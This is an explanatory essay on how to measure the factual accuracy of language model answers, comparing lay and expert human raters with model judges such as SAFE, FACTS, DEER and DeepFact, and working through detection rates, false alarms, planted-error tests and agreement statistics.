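Exam scores help an organiser judge what potential raters know, but the organiser still has to test them on the rating task itself. Someone sitting an exam has to produce the answer, while a rater sees a proposed answer and can look up each claim in it. Checking is often easier, although the proposed answer can lead the rater to pages that repeat its errors. A rater can also say "cannot tell", which an exam normally counts as a failure.

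### Contractors outside their field

Companies don't always send questions to people who know the subject. In December 2024, Google introduced guidance against skipping unfamiliar questions for the GlobalLogic contractors who rate Gemini's answers for truthfulness and other qualities. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* reports concerns that the change could lead to wrong answers on sensitive subjects such as healthcare.

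Google said the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms". In aggregate, they help the company measure how well its systems work, Engadget reports. Google also mentioned FACTS Grounding, its new benchmark for answers based on a supplied text. It mainly covers faithfulness to that text, so it can't replace an expert when a user asks a medical question without supplying a document.

Averaging many ratings removes random mistakes, but not a shared tendency to miss errors. If a share *e* of answers is wrong, and raters have a detection rate *d* and a false alarm rate *f*, the share they mark as wrong is

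$$d\,e + f(1-e) = f + (d-f)\,e$$

If lay raters mark 58% of wrong answers and 14% of correct answers as wrong, as in Denecke and Gabarron's study, they would mark about 23% of all answers as wrong when 20% are. If the developer then halved the real error rate to 10%, they would mark about 18%. The ten-point improvement would appear as a drop of about four points, regardless of the number of raters.

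Rater mistakes can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A gets 20% of answers wrong and model B 25%, but B writes so convincingly that raters notice only 30% of its errors. If they wrongly flag correct answers at the same rate for both models, they mark 23% of A's answers and 18% of B's as wrong, so B seems more accurate. Such a case is plausible, because Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers noticed fewer errors in assertive answers.

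When contractors note that an answer is outside their expertise, the organiser could prevent some of this by excluding their accuracy rating and sending the answer to someone else.

### Dividing the work

Trained raters are often sufficient when a reliable source states the fact plainly, as with the year of the Suez nationalisation. Nvidia's raters became much more consistent, without needing degrees, after the organisers clarified borderline cases and removed unreliable people. But practice can't teach a rater to recognise a dangerous dose. The choice of raters also seems to have affected the ranking more than the rating method did in Freitag and colleagues' translation study.

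Many organisers will want a mixture, in which cheaper raters look at everything and experts see only the doubtful answers. How well this works depends on what counts as doubtful. Suppose 100 of 1,000 medical answers are inaccurate and one lay person judges each, with the average rates from Denecke and Gabarron's study:

| Answers sent to experts | Number sent | Inaccurate ones among them | Inaccurate ones missed |
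|---|---|---|---|
| Those the lay rater rejected | 180 | 58 | 42 |
| Those the lay rater rejected or was neutral about | 300 | 77 | 23 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |

Sending experts the neutral cases as well requires 120 more reviews and catches 19 more inaccurate answers. The experts still never see the 23 inaccurate answers that the lay raters accepted. For high-risk subjects such as drug doses, it is safer to send every answer to an expert.

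Experts should also check a random sample of the answers that weren't sent to them. If they check 100 of the remaining 700 and find three inaccurate ones, the 700 probably contain about 21. The true number could easily be half or twice that with such a small sample, so the organiser should enlarge the sample before relying on the estimate.

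## Using a language model to check claims

Even when experts check only the doubtful answers, checking claims by hand is too slow for routine testing. Niwa and colleagues' method also costs $85 per answer, so a test with 1,000 answers costs $85,000, and the developer has to pay again for every new version of the model because each version writes different answers. Developers therefore use a language model, often called a judge, for most of the checking, and use human raters to find out how far they can trust it.

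### How SAFE checks an answer

SAFE, the system from Wei and colleagues, works in four steps. Take the claim in answer A that the Suez Canal "is about 250 kilometres long and has no locks":

1. SAFE splits the sentence into "It is about 250 kilometres long" and "It has no locks".
2. It rewrites each claim so that "It" becomes "The Suez Canal".
3. It searches the web for evidence on each claim.
4. It compares the claim with the search results and judges whether they support it.

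This method works for any question because it doesn't need a reference answer written first. But a mistake in one step carries over to the next. If the rewritten claim names the wrong canal, for example, the search will return good pages about that canal instead of the right one. If each of the four steps is right 97% of the time, independently of the others, all four will be right for only 89% of claims.

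### What it takes to beat human raters

Wei and colleagues compared SAFE's verdicts with human labels on 16,011 claims and found 72.0% agreement, which leaves almost 4,500 disagreements. The conclusion that SAFE outperforms human raters is based on a re-examination of a sample of these disagreements.

Suppose there are only two labels, and SAFE and the human raters are right whenever they agree. If SAFE is right in half of the disagreements, each is right on 86% of claims. If SAFE is right in 70% of them, it is right on about 92% of claims and the raters on about 80%. The agreement rate is the same in both cases, so the comparison depends entirely on how someone settles the disagreements.

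How well a model judge compares with human raters also depends on who the raters are. In Jain and colleagues' study, individual crowdworkers were right on about 75% of sentences, so a judge can beat hurried crowdworkers and still be worse than professional fact-checkers.

The sources available for checking matter as much. A rater who can use only Wikipedia, as in FActScore, has to mark a true claim as unsupported if Wikipedia doesn't mention it, while a program that searches the whole web may find a page that confirms it. The program's rating is then correct because it had more sources, which doesn't show that it would be more accurate than the rater if both used the same ones.

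Whoever settles the disagreements should have full access to sources and shouldn't know which label came from the program. Even then, re-examining disagreements can't reveal cases where the program and the human annotators gave the same wrong label. SAFE's labels matched the human labels on more than 11,500 claims, none of which would be re-examined.

The same questions apply to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model. A language model judge with web access looked for major and minor factual errors in answers to typical ChatGPT prompts. People then assessed the claims the judge had extracted and agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the judge tended to identify more errors correctly than the people did. The card doesn't specify who these people were, what sources they had or who inspected the disagreements.

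It is also hard to tell whether 75% agreement is good, because the agreement expected by chance depends on how common each label is, as with the physicians' verdicts on HealthBench. Chance agreement is 82% if both sides mark 10% of claims as wrong and 50% if both mark half, so 75% could be worse than chance or much better. A detection rate and a false alarm rate would have settled this.

### What OpenAI reports about factual errors

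The GPT-5 card keeps factual errors apart from any measure of preference, and reports both the share of wrong claims and the share of answers with at least one major error:

| Comparison | Share of wrong claims | Share of answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's fast model against GPT-4o | 26% lower | 44% lower |
| GPT-5's reasoning model against o3 | 65% lower | 78% lower |

The second column can fall faster than the first if the new models make fewer major errors in particular, or if they write shorter answers with fewer chances to go wrong. The reductions are also relative, so a 65% reduction could be a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%, and that difference matters a great deal to a user.

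OpenAI ran a second test with public prompts from FActScore and LongFact, a set of questions that call for long, detailed answers. Its older model o3 listed the relevant claims in each answer, checked them in batches of ten with a browsing tool, and marked each one true, false or unsure. By this measure, GPT-5's reasoning model made less than a fifth as many errors as o3.

On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the same model without web access gave wrong answers 40% of the time, compared with 46% for o3. This improvement is much smaller than in the other tests, so a single figure for "fewer hallucinations" would be misleading. The small version of the model answered 22% of the questions correctly, about the same as its predecessor's 24%, but its share of wrong answers was 26% instead of 75%. It mostly declined to answer when it would otherwise have been wrong, which a score based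 only on correct answers would not show.

Later reports use different prompts and measures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) covers three deliberately difficult sets of prompts: fact-heavy conversations, conversations in which users had flagged an error, and medical, legal and financial questions. The larger of two new models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three. The smaller model, Luna, had an error rate over 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions, but only about 30% lower on the other two sets.

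A month later came OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), whose section on hallucinations covers only the conversations that users had flagged. This is how the three sections on factual errors compare:

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.6 update | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Typical conversations and public test prompts | Three difficult sets | User-flagged conversations |
| Share of wrong claims | Yes | Yes | No |
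| Measure for whole answers | At least one major error (typical conversations) | At least one error | Any error, and whether the flagged error recurs |
| Human check of the judge | 75% agreement | Not described | Not described |

Nobody can chain these results together to see how accuracy has changed since GPT-5, because both the prompts and the measures differ.

Flagged conversations can also bias comparisons between models. OpenAI reports that Astra makes substantially fewer errors on them than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the conversations come from users of earlier models. If Sol was one of those models, the test includes prompts chosen because Sol failed on them, and a different model with the same overall error rate would tend to look better. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use, but this warning doesn't cover the comparison between the models.

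Checking whether a model repeats an error that a user has flagged is a good use of a language model judge, because recognising a known error is easier than finding one. Someone should first confirm that the user was right.

### A judge that is usually right and rarely finds an error

Google's *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scores whole answers on four tests instead of counting wrong claims. Parametric contains short factual questions to be answered without web access, Search contains questions that usually need a search tool, and Multimodal contains questions about images. Grounding tests whether a long answer is faithful to a document. The overall score is the average of the four, so it mixes factual accuracy with faithfulness.

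That average can rise while one of the scores in it falls. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score in December 2025, 68.8%, compared with 62.1% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Grounding, 69.0% compared with 74.2%.

The separate tests are more informative. On Parametric, o3 answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5 (57.0% against 55.7%). But GPT-5 declined 13.3% of the questions and o3 only 1.9%, so GPT-5 was right more often when it answered (64.3% against 58.2%). On Search, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet was right on 89.7% of the questions it attempted, the highest of any model, but it declined 22.2% of all questions.

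Cheng and colleagues also publish how well different judges matched human labels for 320 answers in the Grounding test. From the published percentages one can work out that people considered 252 of the answers grounded and 68 ungrounded, and how many of each the judges got right:

| Judge | Agreement with human labels | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old instructions | 80.9% | 15% | 1% |
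| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new instructions | 75.9% | 49% | 17% |
| GPT-5, new instructions | 71.6% | 68% | 27% |
| Calling every answer grounded | 78.8% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people most often but caught only 10 of the 68 ungrounded answers. The researchers sensibly chose the judges in the second and third rows using a score that gives grounded and ungrounded answers equal weight, rather than plain agreement. Both judges agree with people less often than a program that approves everything, but unlike that program, they find errors.

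They are still weak judges, and this affects the leaderboard. Averaged over the two, the detection rate is 58% and the false alarm rate is 22%. If these rates apply to every model, a real difference of 10 percentage points between two models shrinks to less than 4, and a model that never made a claim the document didn't support would score only about 78%. Cheng and colleagues think the scores leave considerable room for progress, but on Grounding the best models may already be close to the highest score these judges would give. The judges' rates could be better on ordinary answers than on this test set, so 78% is only a rough estimate of that highest score.

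The Multimodal judge did better with a list of facts that people had written for each image. It caught 78% of the answers with contradictions, although 37% of the answers it flagged were false alarms. It separately records whether the answer covers the essential facts. One description of a mural includes all four essential facts and would probably have received a good overall rating, but it fails because it puts the artist's name in white on the painting when the name is in black below it.

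### Whole reports and their sources

Judging quality and checking claims can also be separate steps in one test. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) evaluates reports by "deep research" systems, which search the web in many steps before writing. One model scores the whole report on 101 criteria, such as whether it fulfils the request and whether its arguments are sound. Another extracts the report's claims and compares them with the web pages the report cites.

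Many sentences in a report have no citation of their own because they build on earlier ones. DEER handles these by having a model identify the earlier sentences that each sentence depends on and adding their citations:

$$\mathcal{V}(s) = \mathcal{C}(s) \cup \bigcup_{k \in R(s)} \mathcal{C}(k)$$

Here *C*(*s*) is the set of sources cited in sentence *s*, *R*(*s*) is the set of earlier sentences that *s* depends on, and *V*(*s*) is the full set of sources to check. Suppose a report cites a history of the Suez Canal for the nationalisation in 1956, and the next sentence adds that the company's shareholders objected. The judge checks the claim about the shareholders against the same history.

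The two kinds of score can differ widely. The quality column below is the average of the five scores that don't concern evidence, while "integrity" covers whether the sources support the claims. Both use a scale up to 10:

| System | Quality | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 7.0 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning and web search | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI's deep research system | 6.3 | 7.1 |
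| Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning and web search | 6.1 | 7.0 |

Web search made no difference to the quality of GPT-5's reports but more than doubled their integrity score. Someone who chose a system by quality alone would pick GPT-5 and have no reason to turn on search. Part of this gap between quality and integrity is intentional, since the quality criteria exclude evidence, which is assessed in the other step.

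DEER checks claims only against the report's own sources and leaves out claims for which it can't identify a source anywhere in the report, so a low integrity score doesn't mean that a report is false. A true report without citations would score badly, and a false claim that repeats a bad source would pass. The least reliable step is sorting claims into those to check and those to leave out. GPT-5-mini found about 92% of the claims in the test material, but its F1 for assigning them to the right type was only 69 out of 100.

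Checking is cheap once the claims and sources are ready. With 20 claims per batch, Han and colleagues paid $3.46 per 1,000 claims. At that rate, checking an answer with 10 claims costs about 3.5 cents, less than FActScore paid human raters for a single claim. A complete DEER evaluation, including the quality scores, costs $0.50 to $1 per report.

### Passages too short to settle a claim

Judges often see only part of a source, because search results usually show just a sentence or two from each page. Those sentences may confirm that Nasser announced the nationalisation but leave out the year. The judge then has to guess whether the year is right or call the claim unsupported.

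Han and colleagues measured a similar effect. Retrieving parts of the sources reduced the cost from $3.46 to $0.95 per 1,000 claims, but the F1 for verdicts fell from 91.6 to 87.3. With batches of 10, F1 fell from 90.9 to 83.1. The saving is about a quarter of a cent per claim, which hardly justifies the lower F1 when the purpose is to find errors. Grouping claims saved money without lowering F1. Checking them one at a time cost $12.84 per 1,000 and gave an F1 of 87.3.

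Claims that cite videos are harder to check because much of the evidence isn't text. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2026) collected 11,943 claims for which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited a YouTube video. Three language models judged whether each video supported the claim, using only its transcript, title, description and upload date. This measures faithfulness to the video, not factual accuracy.

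The researchers checked what the text had left out by giving one judge the videos themselves for about 1,000 claims, half of which had counted as unsupported. The number of supported claims rose by about 125, equal to roughly a quarter of the apparent errors, although some verdicts may have changed only because the judge answered a second time. An organiser who can't provide the full source should let the judge answer "cannot tell" and send those claims to a person.

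### One set of claims, three error rates

The three judges in the video audit also applied different standards, even though they had the same instructions and evidence. For general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.2 marked 18.7% of claims as unsupported, compared with 6.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and 6.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

Most of the difference comes from the "overstated" category, which covers claims that exaggerate what the video conveys. GPT-5.2 put 60% of the claims it judged unsupported in this category. Without it, the three figures are 7.4%, 5.6% and 5.8%. The judges broadly agree on how many claims contradict the video or add details that aren't in it, but not on how much exaggeration to tolerate. An organiser can avoid much of this problem by reporting exaggeration separately and giving the judge examples of what to accept.

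Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello report that all three judges gave the same verdict on 87.7% of claims, but unanimous verdicts are easy when nearly all claims are supported. For general-knowledge questions, the verdict was unanimous on 85.0% of claims. Combined with the error rates above, this implies that the judges disagreed on at least 70% of the claims that any of them had flagged, which are the claims where an organiser would need agreement.

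In a random sample of 100 claims, perhaps five would be unsupported, so a judge that approved everything would look 95% accurate. The researchers therefore tested the judges on samples with about equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. One person labelled 101 claims from a balanced sample and found 46 of them unsupported. Gemini 3 Flash caught all 46, GPT-5.2 missed one and Grok missed seven. The judges matched a second person's labels for a different sample less well, agreeing on between 80% and 90% of them. The two people agreed with each other on 88% of the 49 claims they both labelled.

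Catching 46 out of 46 looks like a perfect detection rate, but the researchers had balanced the samples by Gemini 3 Flash's own verdicts. About half of the claims were ones it had already flagged, whereas in the full data it flagged only about 5%. To get the detection rate for the full data, one has to weight the two halves:

$$d = \frac{q\,a}{q\,a + (1-q)\,m}$$

Here *q* is the share of claims that the judge flags, *a* is the share of flagged claims that are unsupported, and *m* is the share of approved claims that are unsupported. In the sample, 46 of the 51 flagged claims were unsupported, so *a* is 90%. None of the roughly 50 approved claims were unsupported, so the best estimates are zero for *m* and 100% for the detection rate. But with only 50 approved claims checked, *m* could still be as high as about 6%, in which case the judge would have caught only 44% of the unsupported claims.

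The judge wrongly flagged 5 of the 55 supported claims in the sample, or 9%, but with the weighting, the rate in the full data would be about 0.5%. Balanced samples are still a good way to test a judge if the organiser corrects for the balance and checks many more of the claims that the judge approved. If 300 approved claims contain no errors, *m* is probably below 1%.

### Mistakes that judge and model share

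A judge may also miss an error because it has learned the same falsehood as the model it is checking. If both models' training data contained many pages with the wrong year, 1952, the judge may accept that year despite search results that contradict it. The risk should be greatest when both models come from the same company, since their training data is likely to be similar.

A new model can seem more accurate than an old one only because it shares more errors with the judge. Suppose 10% of the old model's claims are wrong, and the judge shares 20% of these errors, misses all of those, and catches 90% of the rest. The measured error rate is then 7.2%. If the new model is also wrong 10% of the time but shares 60% of its errors with the judge, the measured rate falls by half to 3.6%, although users see just as many errors.

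In the GPT-5 tests with public prompts, o3 judged both its own answers and GPT-5's. If o3 tended to overlook its own mistakes, GPT-5's advantage would have looked smaller than it was, so this bias would not explain the result. In the video audit, Gemini 3 Flash judged another Gemini model and was about as lenient as Grok, a model from a different company. There is therefore no clear sign of favouritism, but the researchers acknowledge that all three judges could still miss the same errors.

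Models tend to favour their own outputs, and the most common remedy is to use judges from different companies. For Grounding, Cheng and colleagues average the verdicts of a Google model and an OpenAI model. For Parametric, they use only Gemini 2.5 Pro, after finding that a panel with o3 and Grok 4 ranked the models the same way. A single judge is less risky there because it only compares each answer with a reference. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also proposed the reference answers. Three people with web access verified each one, which should have removed most errors, though people may accept a proposed answer too readily.

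Using several judges doesn't help when they have all learned the same falsehood or all find the same wrong page. Human raters therefore have to check claims that the judges unanimously approved, and they should search for evidence before they see the judges' explanation. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello's results suggest starting with claims that share few nouns with the video's text, which were much more likely to be judged unsupported. However, the judges made those judgments, and they may have had trouble recognising paraphrases.

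### Specialist claims

The evidence is thinnest on specialist subjects, where human raters are also most expensive. Cheng and colleagues told the people who wrote the Grounding prompts to avoid questions that need expert knowledge, so the judges' modest results come from the easier cases. OpenAI reports large improvements on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts but doesn't say whether doctors, lawyers or accountants checked the judge that measured them.

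DEER offers some evidence that experts can help a judge without reading every answer. For each of its 50 tasks, a specialist listed what a good report should contain, and a second specialist reviewed the list. Han and colleagues then compared five language models' scores for 45 reports with scores from experts in the subject:

| What the judge received | Correlation with experts | Agreement among the five judges |
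|---|---|---|
| A request for an overall score | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Broad criteria | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Detailed criteria | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Detailed criteria and the specialist's list | 0.75 | 0.55 |

Two experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.81. Detailed criteria alone didn't help, which makes sense, because a judge has to know the subject to tell whether an argument is sound. Knowledge of the subject did help, although 45 reports are too few to be confident about the size of the effect. The scores also measure overall quality, so they don't show that the judge got better at spotting false specialist claims.

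The specialists worked from questions and answers in Humanity's Last Exam, the test set in which outside experts disputed a large share of the chemistry and biology answers. They reviewed the original answers and may have corrected some, but any error they missed could have ended up in the list. A judge would then penalise reports that got the point right. A specialist who writes such a list should record a source for each item, so that a second expert can check the item against its source as well as judge whether it sounds right.

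## Testing whether the accuracy rating finds more errors

A separate accuracy rating takes extra time and money, so an organiser should test whether it finds errors that overall preference ratings miss. The test requires answers whose errors the organiser already knows.

### A test with planted errors

The organiser starts with 100 answers that someone has checked claim by claim and found correct. The organiser then copies each answer and makes one fact wrong, such as changing 1956 to 1952 in answer B about the Suez Canal. The two versions have the same length, layout and tone, so the error is the only reason to prefer one over the other.

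Two groups of raters then compare the same pairs. One group picks the better answer under the usual instructions for overall ratings. The other picks the more accurate answer, with the time and sources planned for the accuracy rating. Nobody should be in both groups, because Hosking and colleagues found that checking for errors can change a rater's overall scores. Wu and Aji also planted errors, but their human raters answered the accuracy question on the same screen as the other questions.

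The organiser should randomly assign raters from the same pool to the groups, since the choice of raters can matter more than the method, as it did in Freitag and colleagues' translation study. If the accuracy group also gets more time or better sources, the test compares two complete procedures rather than two questions. That comparison is enough to decide which procedure to pay for. To find out whether the question itself matters, a third group can give overall preferences with the same time and sources as the accuracy group.

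The planted errors should resemble the model's own, so the best source is a list of errors that fact-checkers have found in its earlier answers. The test still makes errors easier to find than they are in ordinary work, because the rater sees two nearly identical versions side by side and can look for the error where they differ.

### What 58 and 81 correct choices mean

Suppose the preference group picks the correct version in 58 of the 100 pairs and the accuracy group in 81. These invented results break down as follows:

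| | Accuracy group right | Accuracy group wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference group right | 52 | 6 | 58 |
| Preference group wrong | 29 | 13 | 42 |
| Total | 81 | 19 | 100 |

The 65 pairs on which both groups were right or both were wrong don't favour either method. McNemar's test therefore uses only the other 35. If the methods were equally good, these pairs would split about evenly, like 35 coin tosses. With *b* pairs that only the accuracy group got right and *c* that only the preference group got right, the test statistic is

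$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(29-6)^2}{29+6} \approx 15.1$$

By chance alone, the statistic would exceed 3.84 in 5% of tests, and a split as uneven as 29 to 6 would occur in about 1 in 10,000. The accuracy group's lead is 23 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 12 to 34. If the 35 pairs had split 20 to 15, the statistic would be 0.7, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

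The calculation assumes the pairs are independent. If the organiser plants five errors in each of 20 answers, or one rater judges dozens of pairs, the results will look more certain than they are.

The preference group's 58 correct choices don't mean that raters noticed 58 errors. A rater who sees no difference still has to choose, and will pick the correct version half the time. If raters notice a share *s* of the errors and guess on the rest, then

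$$s + \frac{1-s}{2} = 0.58 \quad\text{so}\quad s = 2 \times 0.58 - 1 = 0.16$$

Raters in the preference group may therefore have noticed only 16 errors and guessed on the other 84 pairs, getting 42 right by luck. The same calculation gives 62 noticed errors for the accuracy group. With 100 pairs, these estimates are rough. Anything from 0 to about 35 noticed errors would fit the preference group's data.

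Asking raters to point to the error after they choose helps identify guesses, since someone who picks the right version but can't say what is wrong with the other one was probably guessing. The organiser should ask the preference group only after it has finished all its pairs, or the raters will start looking for errors.

The six pairs that only the preference group got right are not good evidence that overall ratings catch errors the accuracy rating misses. The accuracy group was wrong on 19 pairs, and the preference group would have got nine or ten of those right by guessing.

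Overall ratings are also more likely to reflect errors in this test than in ordinary work. A rater who notices the wrong year has no reason to prefer that version despite the error. In ordinary work, the answer with the error might be clearer or more complete, so the rater might still choose it.

### Counting false alarms

One version in every pair contains an error, so these comparisons can't show how often raters reject correct answers. The organiser also needs raters to label a batch of single answers, some with a planted error and some without. A rater who marks every answer as wrong would have a detection rate of 100%, but also a false alarm rate of 100%.

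The false alarm rate matters most when errors are uncommon. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers contain an error, and two protocols each find 124 of those 200, a detection rate of 62%. If the first has a false alarm rate of 5%, it also flags 40 correct answers, and about three quarters of its flags are right. If the second has a false alarm rate of 30%, it also flags 240 correct answers, and only about a third of its flags are right.

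Organisers can hide the same known-answer items in routine work to measure individual raters, but a small number of items gives only a rough estimate. If a rater catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 60%, with a margin of about 21 percentage points. With 100 planted errors, the margin is about 10 points. Organisers also need plenty of correct items, because the false alarm rate is calculated from those alone.

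When several good raters reject an item labeled correct, someone should first recheck the label, as the disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam show.

### Why agreement doesn't prove accuracy

Known-answer items take work to prepare, so many organisers report how often raters agree instead. Agreement is easy to calculate, but it can be very high even when raters find almost no errors.

Suppose two raters check the same 100 claims. Each marks three as wrong, but they choose different ones. They agree on the other 94 claims, so their agreement is 94%. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for the agreement expected by chance:

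$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same number of marks but placed them at random. Both raters accept 97% of claims, so

$$p_e = 0.97^2 + 0.03^2 = 0.9418 \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.94 - 0.9418}{1 - 0.9418} \approx -0.03$$

A kappa below 0 means that these raters agree slightly less than they would at random.

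Kappa doesn't measure accuracy either. Suppose 10 of the 100 claims are wrong and every mark is correct:

| | Agreement | Kappa | Each rater's detection rate | Errors found by the two together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters mark three different errors each | 94% | −0.03 | 30% | 6 of 10 |
| Raters mark the same three errors | 100% | 1.00 | 30% | 3 of 10 |

The raters who agree perfectly find half as many errors between them, so filtering out disagreement, as HelpSteer2's organisers did, can hide errors.

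The overlap between raters can help to estimate how many errors remain. If two raters working separately find six real errors each and three of these are the same, each has found half of the other's errors. If each also found about half of all the errors, the total is

$$\frac{6 \times 6}{3} = 12$$

The two raters have found nine different errors between them, so the estimate is that about three remain. The real number is probably higher, because raters tend to find the same easy errors and miss the same hard ones.

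*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of when language models should use tools such as web search, reports near-total agreement between people and a language model judge. The judge checked the claims in the models' answers. To test it, three people reviewed its verdicts on claims from 100 answers. They agreed with 99.7%, 99.9% and 92.1% of the verdicts.

The first two people agreed with each other on 99.8% of the claims they shared, but they rejected so few verdicts that their agreement would be high even by chance. The third person rejected 7.9%, and their agreement with the other two was close to chance level after correction. Wu and colleagues warn against treating the high percentages as proof of a reliable judge, and call the exercise a limited check.

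The judge may have been right nearly every time, but people who approve verdicts without searching would produce the same figures. An organiser could tell which is true by secretly reversing some verdicts. If 30 of 300 verdicts are reversed, a person who still endorses 99.7% of the 300 rejects only one, and so misses at least 29 of the 30.

### DeepFact: specialists on known-answer items

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) used hidden items with known answers to test how well experts check long research reports written by AI systems. The experts were PhD students in fields such as control theory, public health and education, and each had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author in the area they checked. Each expert wrote their own research questions, then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The test set contains 15 reports, which implies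 only five experts at three reports each.

The experts judged whether the published literature supported sentences from these reports. Of the 621 sentences, 143 were known-answer items. The researchers had made 120 of these by planting an error in a real sentence from a report. One error credited two studies with each other's findings. Another changed "about one per 1,000 bacterial cells" to one in 300. A third described a factor associated with better listening scores as their main cause.

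Planting errors takes less work than finding them, because the organiser only has to confirm that the change made the sentence wrong. The other 23 items were narrow claims, each with a citation. A language model and then a person confirmed that the cited source supported each one.

The experts earned about $30 an hour and knew they had to pass hidden tests to get full pay. Working alone, they were right on 60.8% of the known-answer items, although they reported high confidence in their verdicts.

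Because 84% of the items contained planted errors, an expert who rejected every item would have scored 84%. The published accuracy figure combines items with and without errors, so it gives only a range for the detection rate. The experts got 87 of the 143 items right. If these include all 23 correct sentences, the experts caught 64 of the 120 errors, or 53%. If the experts rejected every correct sentence, they caught 87 errors, or 73%.

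Experts could be right on more than 61% of ordinary sentences. Excluding the planted errors, 27% of the test sentences were unsupported. If experts detected 53% of these and raised no false alarms, they would be right on about 87% of the sentences. They would still miss nearly half of the errors, so their labels alone would be a poor standard for testing a fact-checking program.

### Reopening disputed labels

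Huang and colleagues then used a procedure they call Audit-then-Score. A program checks every sentence and compares its verdict with the current label. If they differ, the program must submit evidence and a written explanation. An expert compares these with the reasons for the current label and changes the label only if the program's case is stronger. The researchers score the program after these corrections, so it doesn't lose points for contradicting a label that turns out to be wrong.

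The experts went through three such audits, each with evidence from a stronger program. The first, SmolAgents, is a general search agent. The other two are versions of DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own fact-checker, which searches for documents and generates follow-up questions about each one.

| Round | Program that challenged the labels | Sentences needing expert work | Share of expert time | Accuracy on known-answer items |
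|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| First audit | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| Second audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| Third audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

The audits took about a third of the experts' total time, less than the first round. But the whole dataset, which also includes 323 sentences from computer science reports, took more than 400 hours, or at least 25 minutes per sentence.

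An organiser can save some of this work by auditing only a sample of the disputes. In a replay of the recorded decisions, auditing a random three quarters of the disputes gave 89.5% accuracy after the third audit, close to the 90.9% from auditing all of them. Auditing only a quarter gave 76.2%.

Sentences from the same report aren't independent, so the researchers tested the gains by resampling whole reports. They drew 15 reports at random, allowing repeats, recalculated the gain, and repeated the process 20,000 times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results. For the third audit, it runs from 1.4 to 7.9 points around an estimated gain of 4.9 (the figures in the table imply 5.6). A few unusual reports therefore don't explain the improvement.

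### What raised the experts' accuracy

Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* attributes the rise from 60.8% to 90.9% to the format of the task. An expert who starts from scratch has to find and interpret all the evidence, while an auditor can concentrate on comparing two concrete cases. This explanation is plausible, but the rise could have other causes.

Better judgment explains some of it. The published percentages for changes of verdict match the first audit, and they translate into these numbers of items:

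| Expert's first verdict | Program's verdict | Items | Right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The program alone was right on 104 items, and the experts were right on 115 after the audit. They accepted 80% of the correct challenges and resisted 83% of the wrong ones, so they did more than copy the program.

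The programs' evidence mattered too, since the experts had got those 40 items wrong without it. When programs audited each other with no human judgment involved, the result was also more accurate than the audited program alone. It made little difference whether the stronger program audited the weaker one or the reverse, which suggests that the available evidence limited the results more than the auditor's skill did.

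Repeated exposure may also have made the experts more accurate. They returned to the same reports up to four times, and Huang and colleagues say that growing familiarity made the later rounds faster. All three audits supplied new evidence, so no round measured the effect of rereading alone.

The procedure reopens only disputed labels, so the experts probably didn't look again at most of the 16 items on which both sides were wrong. The fact that they corrected none of these items is therefore only weak evidence against an effect of repetition.

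The experts may also have become more willing to reject sentences. With so many planted errors, greater suspicion alone would raise their score. After the third audit, they misjudged 13 items. If all 13 were correct sentences, the experts caught every planted error but rejected 57% of the correct sentences. If all 13 were planted errors, they caught 89% of the planted errors and rejected no correct sentences. Separate rates for correct sentences and planted errors would show whether the experts had become more willing to reject sentences.

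An organiser could separate the effect of new evidence from the effect of a second look by having three groups of experts recheck the same disputed labels. One group would use only their own notes, another would use evidence from a second expert, and the third would use evidence from a program. Any improvement in the first group would come from the second look.

About a month later, the researchers showed the experts the known-answer items and explained how they had made them. The experts agreed with 99.3% of the labels. This supports the labels, but less strongly than an independent check would, because the experts already knew the intended answers.

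### Programs scored against the audited labels

The final labels also show why a program's detection rate needs a false alarm rate beside it. DeepFact-Eval was right on 83.4% of sentences and SAFE, the fact-checking system described earlier, on 55.9%, with GPT-4.1 as the language model for both. The published scores for each program imply roughly these rates:

| Program | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
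|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 80% | 59% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 77% | 12% |

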